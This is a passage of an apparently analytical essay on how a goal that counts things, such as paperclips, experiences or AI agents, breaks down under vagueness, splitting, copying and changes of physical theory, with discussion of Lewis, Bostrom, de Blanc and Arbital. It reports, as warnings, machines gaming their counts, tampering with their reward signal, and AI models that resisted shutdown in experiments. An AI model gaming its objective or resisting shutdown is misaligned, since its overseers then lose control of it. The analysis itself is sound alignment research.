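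Lewis offers two solutions. One concerns the criterion of application and uses precisifications. A precisification is one permissible way of making a vague word exact. Each precisification of "cloud" applies to exactly one of the 1,024 candidates, and different precisifications pick different candidates. "There is one cloud" is true on every precisification, so we can assert it without deciding which candidate we mean. Similarly, if a famous architect designed both the main building and the attached garage, we can truly say that the architect designed Fred's house without deciding whether "house" includes the garage.

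The usual objection is that there is definitely a cloud, yet no object is definitely a cloud. Lewis admits that this is peculiar, but compares it to owing someone a horse when there is no particular horse that you owe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another complaint, that the solution assumes what it should explain. A precisification is permissible only if it picks a single candidate, and the main reason for requiring this seems to be that we already believed there was one cloud. This is a reasonable complaint about a theory of what "cloud" means, but it matters much less to someone writing a goal, who can stipulate that each cloud counts once.

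The other solution in Lewis's essay accepts all 1,024 candidates as clouds but treats them as almost one, because any two share almost all their droplets and so are almost identical. Strictly there are 1,024 clouds, but in most conversations "one" is close enough to the truth. The philosopher Hud Hudson objects that we can also count strictly, and even then there seems to be only one cloud. The solution also fails when the candidates differ more substantially. Fred's house with the garage is not almost identical to the house without it, so on this view Fred would own two houses.

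A further difficulty for a counting goal, which Lewis notes in passing, is that almost-identity, like overlap, doesn't sort things into the separate groups that a count requires. If we ignore differences of up to five droplets, the bare core is the same cloud as the core plus five, which is the same cloud as the core plus all ten. But the bare core and the core plus ten are different clouds, because they differ by more than five droplets.

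Geach's solution avoids that difficulty. He held that the 1,001 candidates are different lumps of feline tissue but the same cat. On his view, "is the same cat as" sorts things into separate groups, and all the candidates fall into one group, so there is one cat. Critics reply that if two candidates are the same cat, whatever is true of one should be true of the other, yet one contains a hair that the other lacks. Geach has to deny that principle, and many philosophers think this refutes him.

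Lewis adds that naming the kind helps with newspapers but not with cats. If you hold up Monday's and Tuesday's copies of the Melbourne *Age* and ask whether they are the same, he doesn't know how to answer until you specify "same newspaper" or "same issue". With the candidates for Tibbles, he is as unsure about "same cat" and "same lump" as about "same". These are good objections to Geach's theory of identity, but a goal can use a relation like Geach's without relying on his theory. Whoever writes the goal could define two candidates as the same clip if they share a core, and leave open whether this is really identity.

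David Liebesman, whose counting function assigns a number to two and a half oranges, proposes instead that "cloud" covers more things in some sentences than in others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, when we say how many Fs there are, we normally leave out any F that would count something twice. Yves Klein's painting *Blue Monochrome* contains one colour, even though blue and ultramarine are both colours and the painting is both. Similarly, "one cloud" covers only one of the overlapping candidates. But the restriction doesn't apply to every sentence. In "every shade of a colour is a colour", the word "colour" covers both blue and ultramarine. Liebesman therefore concludes that the claims that generate the puzzle about clouds are consistent.

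The main objection is that someone can deliberately drop the restriction and ask how many clouds there are altogether, which brings the puzzle back. Liebesman answers that counting without the restriction is so hard for us that we shouldn't trust our impressions when we try. That seems right about people, but his rule describes how speakers understand one another. A formula has no conversational context to narrow its domain, so whoever writes a goal as a formula has to include the restriction.

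Avoiding double counting is hard because what counts as double counting depends on the purpose of the count. If a charity sends 50 identical shirts and 50 identical pairs of trousers, it has sent 50 outfits, although there are 2,500 ways to pair them. Yet someone with two very different shirts and two very different pairs of trousers can correctly say they have four outfits. For a machine that maximises outfits, putting another shirt in the charity's box adds no outfits if outfits can't share clothes, and 50 if they can.

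Philosophers have proposed many other ways to get a count of one. E. J. Lowe distinguished a cat from the parcels of matter that make it up, so none of the 1,001 parcels is a cat. Lewis replied that the parcels purr when you pat them, so they are cats too, and the total is 1,002. Peter van Inwagen suggested that a doubtful hair is part of the cat to some degree, such as 0.7. Hudson answered that this makes things worse, because there are infinitely many ways to assign degrees to the hairs and each might produce another candidate. According to Squires (2024), in *A Hylomorphic Solution to the Problem of the Many*, Hudson called his own solution "the least unappealing of a great host of unappealing alternatives". Squires uses a principle from Thomas Aquinas that leaves only one body, while Woods (2019), in *Many, but one*, argues that the many candidates are collectively identical to the single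 cat.

These philosophers disagree about why there is one cat, but hardly anyone disputes that we want the answer to be one. When a cat or a cloud is well separated from any other, whoever writes the goal can use whichever counting rule is easiest to state.

### Where the rules disagree

The rules give different numbers when the overlap is less extreme. The table applies four of them to the cloud, to Fred's house and to two more examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One, from W. V. Quine, is a mountain with two peaks that might be two mountains. The other is a row of seven houses, each sharing a wall with the next. The table ignores doubtful particles except in the cloud column.

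| Rule | Cloud | House with garage | Two peaks | Seven houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every candidate | 1,024 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Count almost identical candidates once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Find the most candidates that share no parts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Apply each precisification in turn | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 7 |

Nobody would say there were three mountains, which counts against the first two rules. The third rule always gives a definite number, but it gives only four houses, because it can include the first, third, fifth and seventh but no two neighbours. C. S. Sutton suggests that we disregard overlap unless it is substantial, and that the relevant overlap is in what the things do. Neighbouring houses shelter different people, so each counts. This gives the right number of houses, but a goal that used it would have to specify what houses are for and how much they may share and still count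 separately.

The fourth rule matches ordinary judgment in every column, but it is the only one that can fail to return a single number. It gives one mountain on some precisifications and two on others, because our use of "mountain" doesn't settle how deep the dip between two peaks must be for them to count as separate mountains. The instability claim holds here, since the ordinary unit has no definite count. Overlap alone doesn't have this effect, because the cloud has far more candidates than the mountain and there is still one cloud on every precisification.

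### Plan A and plan B

Suppose that no items overlap and each is clearly one item, but it is unclear whether some of them are paperclips. Plan A would make 1,000 clear paperclips. Plan B would make 900 clear ones and 300 borderline ones, whose grip is so weak that even people who know all about them are unsure whether to call them paperclips. If borderline items don't count, A scores higher, by 1,000 to 900. If they count in full, B scores higher, by 1,200 to 1,000. If each counts as some fraction *w* of a paperclip, B scores 900 + 300*w*, which is higher than A's score when *w* is greater than 1/3.

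The sum is like the one for stocks that contain half-items, but the values are harder to assign. Half an orange has half the flesh of a whole one, so 0.5 is a natural value. There is no similar quantity for measuring how much of a paperclip a feeble clip is.

Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, discusses a smaller version of this choice. A bowerbird values outcomes by the number of blue objects in them, and there are N already. By pecking to the right it can create one more object that is clearly blue, which gives N + 1. By pecking to the left it can create two borderline blue objects, which gives N + 2 if they are blue and N if they aren't. What the bird should do depends partly on what it is for something to be borderline. There are three leading theories, and they describe plan B differently:

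| What makes an item borderline | Score for plan B | Still to be supplied |
|---|---|---|
| An exact limit that nobody can find | An expected count, 900 + 300*p* | The probability *p* |
| Several permissible limits | A range, such as 900 to 1,200 | A rule for choosing between ranges |
| Being a paperclip to some degree *d* | A weighted sum, 900 + 300*d* | The degree *d*, and a reason to add degrees up |

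The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact limits. On his view, there is a last shade of blue, but we can't discover which it is, because slightly different habits of speech would have put the limit somewhere else. Plan B would likewise have a definite but unknown number of paperclips. If the machine gives each borderline item an even chance of being a paperclip, plan B's expected count is 1,050, so the machine chooses B.

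Of the three theories, only this one makes the goal complete as it stands, because every world has exactly one value. The machine still needs a belief about that value, and it can't improve that belief by examining the clips, since it may already know everything about their shape and strength. Someone has to pick *p*, and that choice decides between the plans, just as the choice of *w* did.

Williams also questions whether the machine should average at all. He thinks an agent should average over uncertainty about the facts but not about what is valuable. If the machine's doubt were about value, plan B's worth would be its actual value rather than an average, and the machine might be unable to tell which plan it should choose. Williams leans towards treating the doubt as factual on Williamson's theory, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

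If "paperclip" has many permissible precisifications, the goal is a set of utility functions, one for each. If all 300 borderline items are exactly alike, no permissible precisification can include some and exclude others, so plan B scores either 900 or 1,200. If the items run in a series from very weak to almost adequate, the line might fall at a different place on each precisification. If it can fall anywhere in the series, there are 301 precisifications, ranging from one that includes none of the items to one that includes all 300. Plan B then beats plan A on 200 of them, loses on 100 and ties on one.

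The theory doesn't specify how to combine these verdicts. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) considers several rules that an agent could add. Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one precisification, so it permits both plans. Under Randomize, the agent chooses at random, with odds that match the share of precisifications favouring each option. The odds are even for the identical items and about two to one in favour of B for the series. A more cautious rule, based on Isaac Levi's work, selects the option with the best worst case, which is plan A because it can't score below 1,000.

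Caprice gives the machine very little guidance. Adding one more clear paperclip to plan A would break a tie between expected counts, but it doesn't change which plans Caprice permits. Caprice also permits choosing a plan with 999 clear paperclips and one borderline one over a plan with 1,000 clear ones, because the two tie on any precisification that includes the borderline item. The machine could refuse options that are never better and sometimes worse, but this would be another addition to the goal. There is still no agreement on how to act when it is indeterminate which options are permissible. Bales (2017) presents a counterexample to two existing answers and proposes two others.

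If things can be paperclips to a degree, the natural score is the sum of the degrees. In Williams's example, two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 bring the total to N + 1.2, so the bowerbird should peck left. If each is blue to degree 0.4, the total is only N + 0.8, and the bird should peck right. Plan B scores 1,020 if its borderline items are paperclips to degree 0.4, and 990 if the degree is 0.3.

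A theory of degrees might determine *d*, although it is hard to believe that our use of the word "paperclip" distinguishes 0.3 from 0.4. Even with exact degrees, the goal need not add them up. It could equally well count everything that is a paperclip to degree 0.5 or more, which would give whole numbers and a different winner.

Small changes of wording can also change the count. In standard logic, the number of blue things equals the number of things of which it is true that they are blue. Williams points out that this equivalence fails if statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false. The bowerbird's first total is then indeterminate, but the second is exactly N, because it isn't true of either new object that it is blue. Some philosophers think that such statements are both true and false, in which case the second total is N + 2. Applied to the plans, "things of which it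 is true that they are paperclips" gives 900 for B on the first theory and 1,200 on the second. A programmer could easily switch between the two wordings without noticing that this determines which plan is chosen.

### Making the word exact

An author can avoid most of this by replacing "paperclip" with measurements, such as the minimum thickness of 0.64 millimetres in the American customs definition. Measurements answer the instability claim for the cases they cover, but the author has to choose limits that the ordinary word doesn't specify. Smaller gaps also remain. A wire might be 0.64 millimetres thick at one end and 0.63 at the other, and the author would have to say where to measure it.

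These gaps seldom matter in an ordinary stocktake, because manufacturers make clips for people who need them to work. But a maximiser has a reason to produce borderline items in bulk, and the way it counts them could determine everything it makes. Suppose a feeble clip takes a quarter of the metal of a good one and counts as 0.4 of a paperclip. The metal for 1,000 good clips would make 4,000 feeble ones, which would score 1,600 rather than 1,000, so the machine would make only feeble clips. If it maximised the count on the strictest precisification instead, it would make only good clips, because feeble ones would score zero.

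## Whether things that split, fuse or are copied have a definite count

Exact limits on thickness and grip can settle which pieces of wire are paperclips, but not how the count changes when clips are joined, split or remade. Suppose a worker welds 100 working clips together in pairs, and every clip can still hold paper. There are 100 clips if each double loop of wire is one clip, and 50 if each connected piece of metal is one. Both rules give the same count for loose clips, so a programmer who tested them only on loose clips would see no difference. But under the second rule, welding the clips halves the count, and a machine could bring it back to 100 by sawing the pairs apart.

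Now suppose the worker bends the same piece of metal into a clip ten times in one day, melting it down each time before bending it again. At most one clip exists at any moment. The total for the day is one if a clip lasts as long as its metal, and ten if melting ends one clip and the next bending starts another.

| What the goal counts | Clips welded in pairs | Clip made ten times |
|---|---|---|
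| Double loops at closing time | 100 | 1 |
| Connected pieces at closing time | 50 | 1 |
| Double loops over the whole day; a clip lasts as long as its metal | 100 | 1 |
| Double loops over the whole day; melting ends a clip | 100 | 10 |
| Connected pieces over the whole day; melting or welding ends a clip | 150 | 10 |

The 150 in the last row is the sum of 100 loose clips in the morning and 50 welded ones in the afternoon. If the clips that a saw cuts free also count as new, a machine with this goal could weld and saw the same metal forever, adding 150 to its count each cycle.

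A goal about paperclips therefore has to specify a time or a period, and a period also requires a rule for when a later clip is the same clip as an earlier one. Counting at a single moment doesn't require that rule, but it gives the machine no reason to keep its clips intact afterward. Counting in clip-seconds doesn't require the rule either, but the welded clips still add either 100 or 50 clip-seconds every second.

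*All the World's a Stage* (Sider 1996) discusses a copper coin that someone melts down on Tuesday. The coin seems to go out of existence, but the lump of copper doesn't. Examining the metal more closely won't reveal the right rule for persistence. Sider holds that the coin and the lump are one thing before Tuesday, and that "will exist after Tuesday" has two meanings, one about keeping the shape of a coin and one about keeping the same copper.

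### One aspen or 47,000

Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, has an estimated 47,000 stems spread over about 43 hectares. They all grew from one seedling's roots, and geneticists treat the whole stand as a single individual. Botanists call one stem, with its own roots or a share of the common ones, a ramet, and they call everything that grew from one seed a genet.

Both counts are definite enough for most purposes, but they would lead a machine to treat the forest very differently. If it maximised ramets, its total would rise whenever Pando sent up another shoot. If it maximised genets, it could cut down all but one of the stems without lowering its total. A count of connected root systems would differ from both, because a deep trench across the stand could split one root system into two without changing the number of genets.

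We also can't apply the unit we choose for aspens to everything alive. Identical twins grow from one fertilised egg, so a machine that counted people the way botanists count genets would count a pair of twins as one person.

### Counting people who divide

Philosophers have paid more attention to an imaginary case in which one person divides into two, each with all of the original's memories. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis treated a person as a whole made up of many brief stages, much as a road is made up of stretches. Two people can share stages, as two roads can share a stretch. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he wrote that the case involves two people all along, who share every stage before the division.

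That seems to put two people in a room where we see one. Lewis answered that we don't always count by identity. If two roads merge for a stretch and Jane has to cross them there, we should tell her that she has one road to cross. On Lewis's account, we are still counting roads, but we treat two roads as the same if they coincide where Jane crosses. Similarly, two people are identical at noon if they have the same stage at noon. Before the division, there are two people counting by identity, but one counting by identity at the time.

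Sider objects that this isn't counting. If someone told him over the telephone that there were two people in his room, and then explained that there was only one "counting by identity-at-the-present-time", he would suspect double talk. He thinks Jane wants to know how many segments of road she must cross, and that we count those by ordinary identity. To support this, he imagines a single road that winds across Jane's path three times. "Three" is a helpful answer, but there is only one road, whether we count by identity or by Lewis's relation. The example is good evidence that people sometimes mean segments when they ask about roads.

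Sider proposes that a person is a stage, so only one person is in the room before the division. But an hour contains infinitely many stages, and we don't want to say that infinitely many people sat in his office during the last hour. He concedes that when we count over a period, "person" refers to the longer-lasting whole. In *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, he accepts that the philosopher Sarah Moss refuted this answer, and offers a new one.

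Whether Lewis's procedure deserves to be called counting hardly matters to someone writing a goal. Having the same stage at noon sorts people into separate groups, so a formula can use it as the criterion of identity, provided the formula specifies noon. Counting Lewis's people by plain identity is stranger, because the number of people in the room today then depends on whether anyone will divide tomorrow. A utility function that scores whole histories can allow for this, but a machine counting today might not know how many people there are.

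If an amoeba and all its descendants divide for five generations, there are 32 amoebas at the end. If each division ends one amoeba and begins two, 63 amoebas existed over the whole period (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). If we treat amoebas as Lewis treats people, only 32 existed, and they shared their earlier stages.

Lewis adds that before the division, a shared stage does the thinking for both people, so each thought belongs to both of them. The number of thinkers can therefore differ from the number of thoughts.

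### Bostrom's divided circuit

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom asks how many experiences, rather than persons, there are when two brains are in exactly the same state. He answers that there are two, partly for ethical reasons and partly because counting them as one would undermine evidence. In an infinite universe, chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere. If identical brains shared a single experience, each possible experience would then occur exactly once, however many brains had it.

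Suppose the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Nearly everyone who measures it will see 2.7, and a few people with faulty instruments or deluded brains will see 3.1. But if we count identical experiences only once, seeing 3.1 is as common as seeing 2.7, and Bostrom argues that our reading would then tell us little about the true temperature. Anyone who counts identical experiences once, as infra-Bayesian physicalism counts identical computations once, would therefore need an account of evidence that doesn't depend on how often each experience occurs.

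Bostrom then asks when the second experience begins. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and imagines dividing one of its copper wires lengthwise:

1. Current flows along the wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane running along the middle of the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
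4. Someone moves the two halves far apart and adjusts the power, so that each carries the original current.

If engineers do this to every wire, logic gate and memory cell, they end up with two computers running the same program. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and the last step only moves apart two things that already work separately, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. No current crossed the middle before or after that, so the difference lies in what would have happened if something had blocked the upper half of the wire. Before the third step, the current would have gone round through the lower half.

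The engineers could insulate the computer gradually, one component at a time. At some point the separated part would be large enough to support a fragment of the experience by itself, and that fragment would then exist twice. Bostrom does not find this very puzzling, because each fragment has a whole number of copies.

But suppose they put insulation everywhere at once, and at any given moment it lets a signal cross with probability *p*. When *p* is 1, the insulation makes no difference, and when *p* is 0, there are two computers. If *p* is high, the halves will usually interfere with each other, but by an extraordinary coincidence the insulation might block every signal for the whole run, and the halves would then behave exactly like two computers. If a system has to be reliable to count as running a program, and reliability comes in degrees, we might have to accept a fractional number of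 experiences, such as 1.78.

Even a single computer can raise this problem. Suppose each of its gates gives the right output 99% of the time. If a program needs 1,000 gate operations, about one run in 23,000 will have no errors. Bostrom imagines such lucky runs on less and less reliable computers, until the gates' outputs are completely random. A perfectly reliable computer has the experience that the program produces, and a random one doesn't. He finds it implausible that the whole experience disappears at one exact level of reliability, so a computer in between might have 0.85 of an experience. It would have no part missing and would feel no different from a whole experience.

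Bostrom holds that the fraction would vary smoothly with reliability, but many formulas fit that description. A gate that gives random outputs is right half the time. If the fraction rises in a straight line from 0 at that point to 1 for perfect gates, a computer whose gates are right 99% of the time would score 0.98. Squaring that gives about 0.96. A hundred such computers on lucky runs would therefore have either 98 experiences or about 96, and a machine's choice between them and 97 perfect computers would depend on the formula. Bostrom also considers that the number may be indeterminate. The fraction would then be a refinement that we add to the ordinary concept, and we would have to choose the formula.

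### The slicing problem

A more recent thought experiment, the slicing problem, replaces Bostrom's wires with water pipes, so that the division is easy to reverse. In this computer, a stream of water stands for 1 and no stream stands for 0. In one kind of gate, two jets that collide fall into a cup and flow on to the output, while a single jet shoots past the cup and drains away. The gate works the same way at every depth from front to back, so a thin sheet can slide lengthwise through all the pipes and gates at once, leaving two complete computers that run the same program. Dye added to one half does not reach the other. Pressing a button pulls out the sheet and turns the two computers back into one.

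If every separate run of the program counts, the button changes the number of runs from one to two and back without adding any water. Seven rounds of slicing would make 128 computers, and a machine could continue until the streams were too thin to work. With very few extra resources, it could maximise the number of computations or, if the program is conscious, the number of experiences.

If identical runs count as one, a machine can't raise the count by slicing a computer in half as long as the halves stay identical. But if the slightest difference makes a second computation, the machine can slice the computer and change one digit in each part. Requiring a larger difference only means it has to change more digits. If the count instead rises gradually as the halves diverge, it can again be a fraction, and it is unclear which half is the original and which is the addition.

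One could avoid the problem by tying experience to a physical quantity, such as the energy in a field. Each half would then have less experience than the whole did, and slicing would leave the total unchanged. This replaces a count with an amount, as the diamond maximiser does, and it requires a theory of consciousness in which the physical material matters as well as the program.

### Between one subject and 201

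Bostrom's cases concern copies of an experience. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) similarly argue that the number of conscious subjects might lie between two whole numbers, or that there might be no fact about which whole number it is. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another, as when someone tastes a cake, feels the warmth of tea and remembers childhood all at once.

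Schwitzgebel and Nelson base their argument on gradual change. Suppose engineers improve a simple AI in tiny steps until it is conscious. Unless it was conscious from the start, it either becomes conscious all at once at some tiny step or passes through a stage in between. They find a sudden change hard to believe, since even freezing water passes through intermediate states. They apply the same reasoning to a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which surgeons join two brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject.

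Their most complicated example is an AI made up of an orbiting computer and 200 robots on the planet below, each with its own processor. If the parts are linked closely enough, the AI is plausibly one subject. If they exchange only occasional messages, there may be 201 subjects. Somewhere between these extremes, an answer of 101 would wrongly suggest something like 101 separate people. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare the system to a complicated cloudscape, whose shape we can describe precisely even when we can't say how many clouds it contains.

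The argument doesn't work against every theory. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a mathematical property of a system's causal structure, always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that it does so by letting tiny changes in structure change the number enormously. Some panpsychists, who think consciousness is everywhere, can also deny that any new subject appears as the brains join.

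Many people object that they can't conceive of such cases. However faint we imagine an experience to be, it is still an experience, so there seems to be no middle ground between having an experience and having none. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the objector is trying to imagine the one definite thing it is like to be an in-between subject, when there is no such thing. We make the same mistake when we try to imagine two partly unified experiences, because imagining them together unifies them. This reply seems right, but their positive case still depends on how implausible one finds a sudden jump.

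They also consider a way to recover whole numbers, which is to count the largest bundles of experiences in which everything is unified with everything else. If experience A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C, this gives two subjects, A-with-B and B-with-C. But suppose a mind has a million unified experiences, plus a green dot and a red dot that are unified with everything except each other. The rule counts two subjects, although the mind works almost exactly like one. With ten such pairs of dots, it counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subjects, because each bundle can include either dot from each pair. The rule gives a definite number, but nobody who wanted more minds would want a machine to use it, because adding one pair of dots doubles the count.

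### One agent or seventeen

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, need a count of AI agents for a practical reason, which is to decide whom the law should hold responsible. They imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and one or more of the AIs ends up routing the family's traffic through a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist. Are the seventeen copies one agent or seventeen? (Including the original would make eighteen.)

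Neither hardware nor software is a good unit for counting AIs. A single conversation can move between chips in different data centres, and instances of one model can have conflicting tasks. Arbel and colleagues propose defining agents as units with coherent goals, because a legal penalty can deter an agent only if it interferes with the agent's goals.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves the other free to pursue their shared aims, so the law should treat them as one agent and punish both. By this test, the seventeen copies are one agent if they share a goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, and seventeen agents if each wants to be the one that succeeds.

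The test is hard to apply, because nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably from its internal workings, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent may also change gradually as it receives new weights, instructions and memories. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. They think this suggests that some models care about their copies, though the models may have reacted to a more alarming prompt. Goals can also overlap only partly, so "has the same goals as" may not sort instances into separate groups, just as almost-identity may not sort clouds.

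Their solution is a legal unit called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Only actions bearing its secure digital certificate would legally count as its own. If all seventeen copies acted for one A-corp, the law would deal with a single agent.

Arbel and colleagues expect the legal units to end up matching real agents. AIs in charge of an A-corp would have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste or steal the A-corp's resources. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money and computing power. This is a prediction about how AIs would compete under laws that don't yet exist. Even if it is correct, some A-corps would contain conflicting goals until competition drove those A-corps out.

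This may be good enough for liability. The number of companies on a register is definite even though their staff change, and a court can fine a company without deciding how many agents work inside it. But the same unit would work badly for a counting goal, because a machine that maximised the number of registered A-corps could raise its score by persuading people to file more forms, without running any more AIs.

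## Whether a count survives a change of physical theory

Cutting, welding and copying change the things a goal counts, while a new physical theory changes only what an agent thinks there is to count. The agent may learn that something it counted as one basic thing is two smaller things joined together, or that its new theory does not include the old kind of thing.

Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs avoids the problem, since the agent has the same sensors whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine want it to change the world, and a machine whose only goal is a certain signal may tamper with the signal instead. In his 2011 paper, he proposes a way to translate the old utility function into the new model.

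### Translating a goal between two models

The procedure applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent's sensors then give a reading that depends on the new state. The agent keeps the same actions and sensors when it changes models, so it can compare how the two models behave.

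To compare them, it uses two maps. One, φ, takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The other, ψ, takes old states to new ones in the same way. The agent can predict what an action will do by translating a new state with φ, applying the old model, and translating the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, this agrees closely with what the new model predicts directly. Write T₀ and T₁ for an action's effects in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for the sensor readings. The maps should then satisfy:

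**ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀, for every action**

**A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀**

De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are the same, and infinite when the approximation gives no chance to something that can happen. The agent chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch. It then scores each new state, s, by averaging the old utility over the old states, r, that φ assigns to it:

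**U₁(s) = the sum over all r of φ(r given s) × U₀(r)**

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search for the best maps, run ten times from random starting points, matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square was matched to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. The right-hand end therefore scores 1 and every other square scores 0, as most people would expect.

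If the agent had instead scored the old squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 from left to right, the new middle square would score about 2.5. A goal whose values were all whole numbers can therefore have fractional values after translation.

### Three tokens and six parts

This example, which isn't from the paper, applies the procedure to a count. A machine has a tray with six slots. It can put a token into an empty slot or take one out, and its sensor shows whether the tray is empty, full or in between. Its utility is the number of tokens in the tray, currently three. The machine then discovers that each token is two parts held together by a bond, so the tray contains six parts. Should its score be 3 or 6?

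The old model has seven states, from zero to six tokens. The new one also has seven, from zero to twelve parts in steps of two. If φ halves the number of parts, so that six parts map to three tokens, the two models agree exactly about every action and every reading. If φ mapped six parts to six tokens, the old model would predict a full tray while the sensor showed a half-full one, and the mismatch would be infinite. The procedure therefore selects three tokens. It makes no difference that the new theory describes the tray with the numeral 6, because de Blanc requires the maps to depend on how states behave and not on what they are called.

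Suppose a furnace breaks all the bonds, including those in the machine's supply of tokens, and each loose part takes up a separate slot. The six loose parts fill the tray, just as six tokens used to, so the best map sends them to six tokens and the score is 6. But if each slot has room for two loose parts, and the machine moves them two at a time, six loose parts behave like three tokens and the score is 3. If a token were instead defined as a bound pair, no tokens would be left.

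| Rule for carrying the goal over | Six parts bound in pairs | Six loose parts |
|---|---|---|
| Best map, one loose part to a slot | 3 | 6 |
| Best map, two loose parts to a slot | 3 | 3 |
| A token is a bound pair | 3 | 0 |
| Count the parts | 6 | 6 |

The first three rules agree as long as the bonds hold, so the machine's behaviour before the furnace couldn't show which of them it was following. The first two differ only in the size of the slots and the machine's grip. It seems wrong for these to affect what the machine's goal is, but the procedure has no other information to use.

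Heating the tray creates a further difficulty if it is one of the machine's own actions. Suppose heating has no effect on tokens in the old theory, and each loose part needs its own slot. Mapping six loose parts to three tokens would fit the old theory of heating but get the full tray wrong, and mapping them to six would do the reverse. No pair of exact maps fits both, so at least one map has to spread its probabilities. If φ assigns probability one half to three tokens and one half to six, the score is 4.5.

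Averaging also can't supply preferences that the old goal lacked. Suppose a machine that measured wire in whole metres learns to measure it in millimetres. If φ rounds down, 2,999 millimetres of wire is worth no more than 2,000. A map that sent 2,500 millimetres half to two metres and half to three would smooth out these jumps in value between whole metres. But the procedure chooses maps by how well the models predict each other, so it needn't choose the one that gives the most sensible scores.

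De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. He calls it ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designer instead writes a specification, and the agent looks for matching structures in its learned model. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. This avoids the dependence on slots and grips, but the designer has to write a specification that will pick out the right things in a theory nobody has thought of yet.

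### An agent that knows only atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that can't translate its goal because it can't consider any other kind of theory. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory inputs. Such a program might predict the inputs perfectly, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

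The variant, AIXI-atomic, therefore considers only programs that simulate universes of classical atoms, as scientists pictured them before the discovery of nuclei. In any such universe it can directly count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, which is how the diamond maximiser measures diamond. It gives each atomic universe a probability, updates the probabilities as webcam images arrive, and takes the action that leads to the most diamond on average.

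Suppose that this agent is in our universe and its webcam shows particles bouncing back from a sheet of gold foil, the result that led physicists to the nucleus. A physicist can conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. It has to explain what the webcam shows using a universe of classical atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest such universe contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. We find this absurd because we have a better explanation, which the agent can't consider.

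AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It gives no weight to the diamonds in our world, because it models them as patterns in the giant computer's memory. Its behaviour would be hard to predict.

Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about diamond made of "ontologically fundamental" carbon. The metaphor is exact. An action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. If the agent gives universes made of quarks zero probability, they add nothing to the sum for any action. If it gives them a positive probability but all the same utility, they add the same amount for every action. In both cases, they can't affect what it chooses.

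One reply to the worry about ontological crises is that an agent whose beliefs and goal share a fixed list of basic things never has one. No evidence can make it abandon the list, so it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to explain what it sees in the old terms. Its utility function still applies unchanged and doesn't need to be translated.

This is true of AIXI-atomic, whose unit is stable, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every counting goal must break down when evidence contradicts the agent's physics. But the people who built AIXI-atomic wanted diamonds in our universe, and a stable unit doesn't help them if nothing here counts as one. The reply also doesn't cover agents that replace their models as they learn, as de Blanc's agent does. Arbital expects a realistic agent to change how it represents diamonds long before it discovers any new physics, because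 it finds a more efficient way to do so.

### Utility rebinding and carbon-14

After discovering nuclei, a sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding*. Because atoms aren't basic in the new theory, the agent would have to search it for the arrangements it used to call carbon atoms and rewrite its goal to refer to them. It would have to do the same again if protons turned out to be made of something else.

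Arbital says that nobody has even a candidate formula for this. That seems slightly too harsh, since de Blanc's procedure is a candidate for very small models, but nobody could run it on theories of physics. The article suggests several directions for research:

- **Matching a description.** The agent could look for things that bond to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral pattern, and repeat the search whenever its model changed.
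- **Tracing causes.** The agent could identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds.
- **Asking the programmers.** The agent could report what it has found and ask what to count. But it would have to find the programmers first, and if its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, it has the same problem again.

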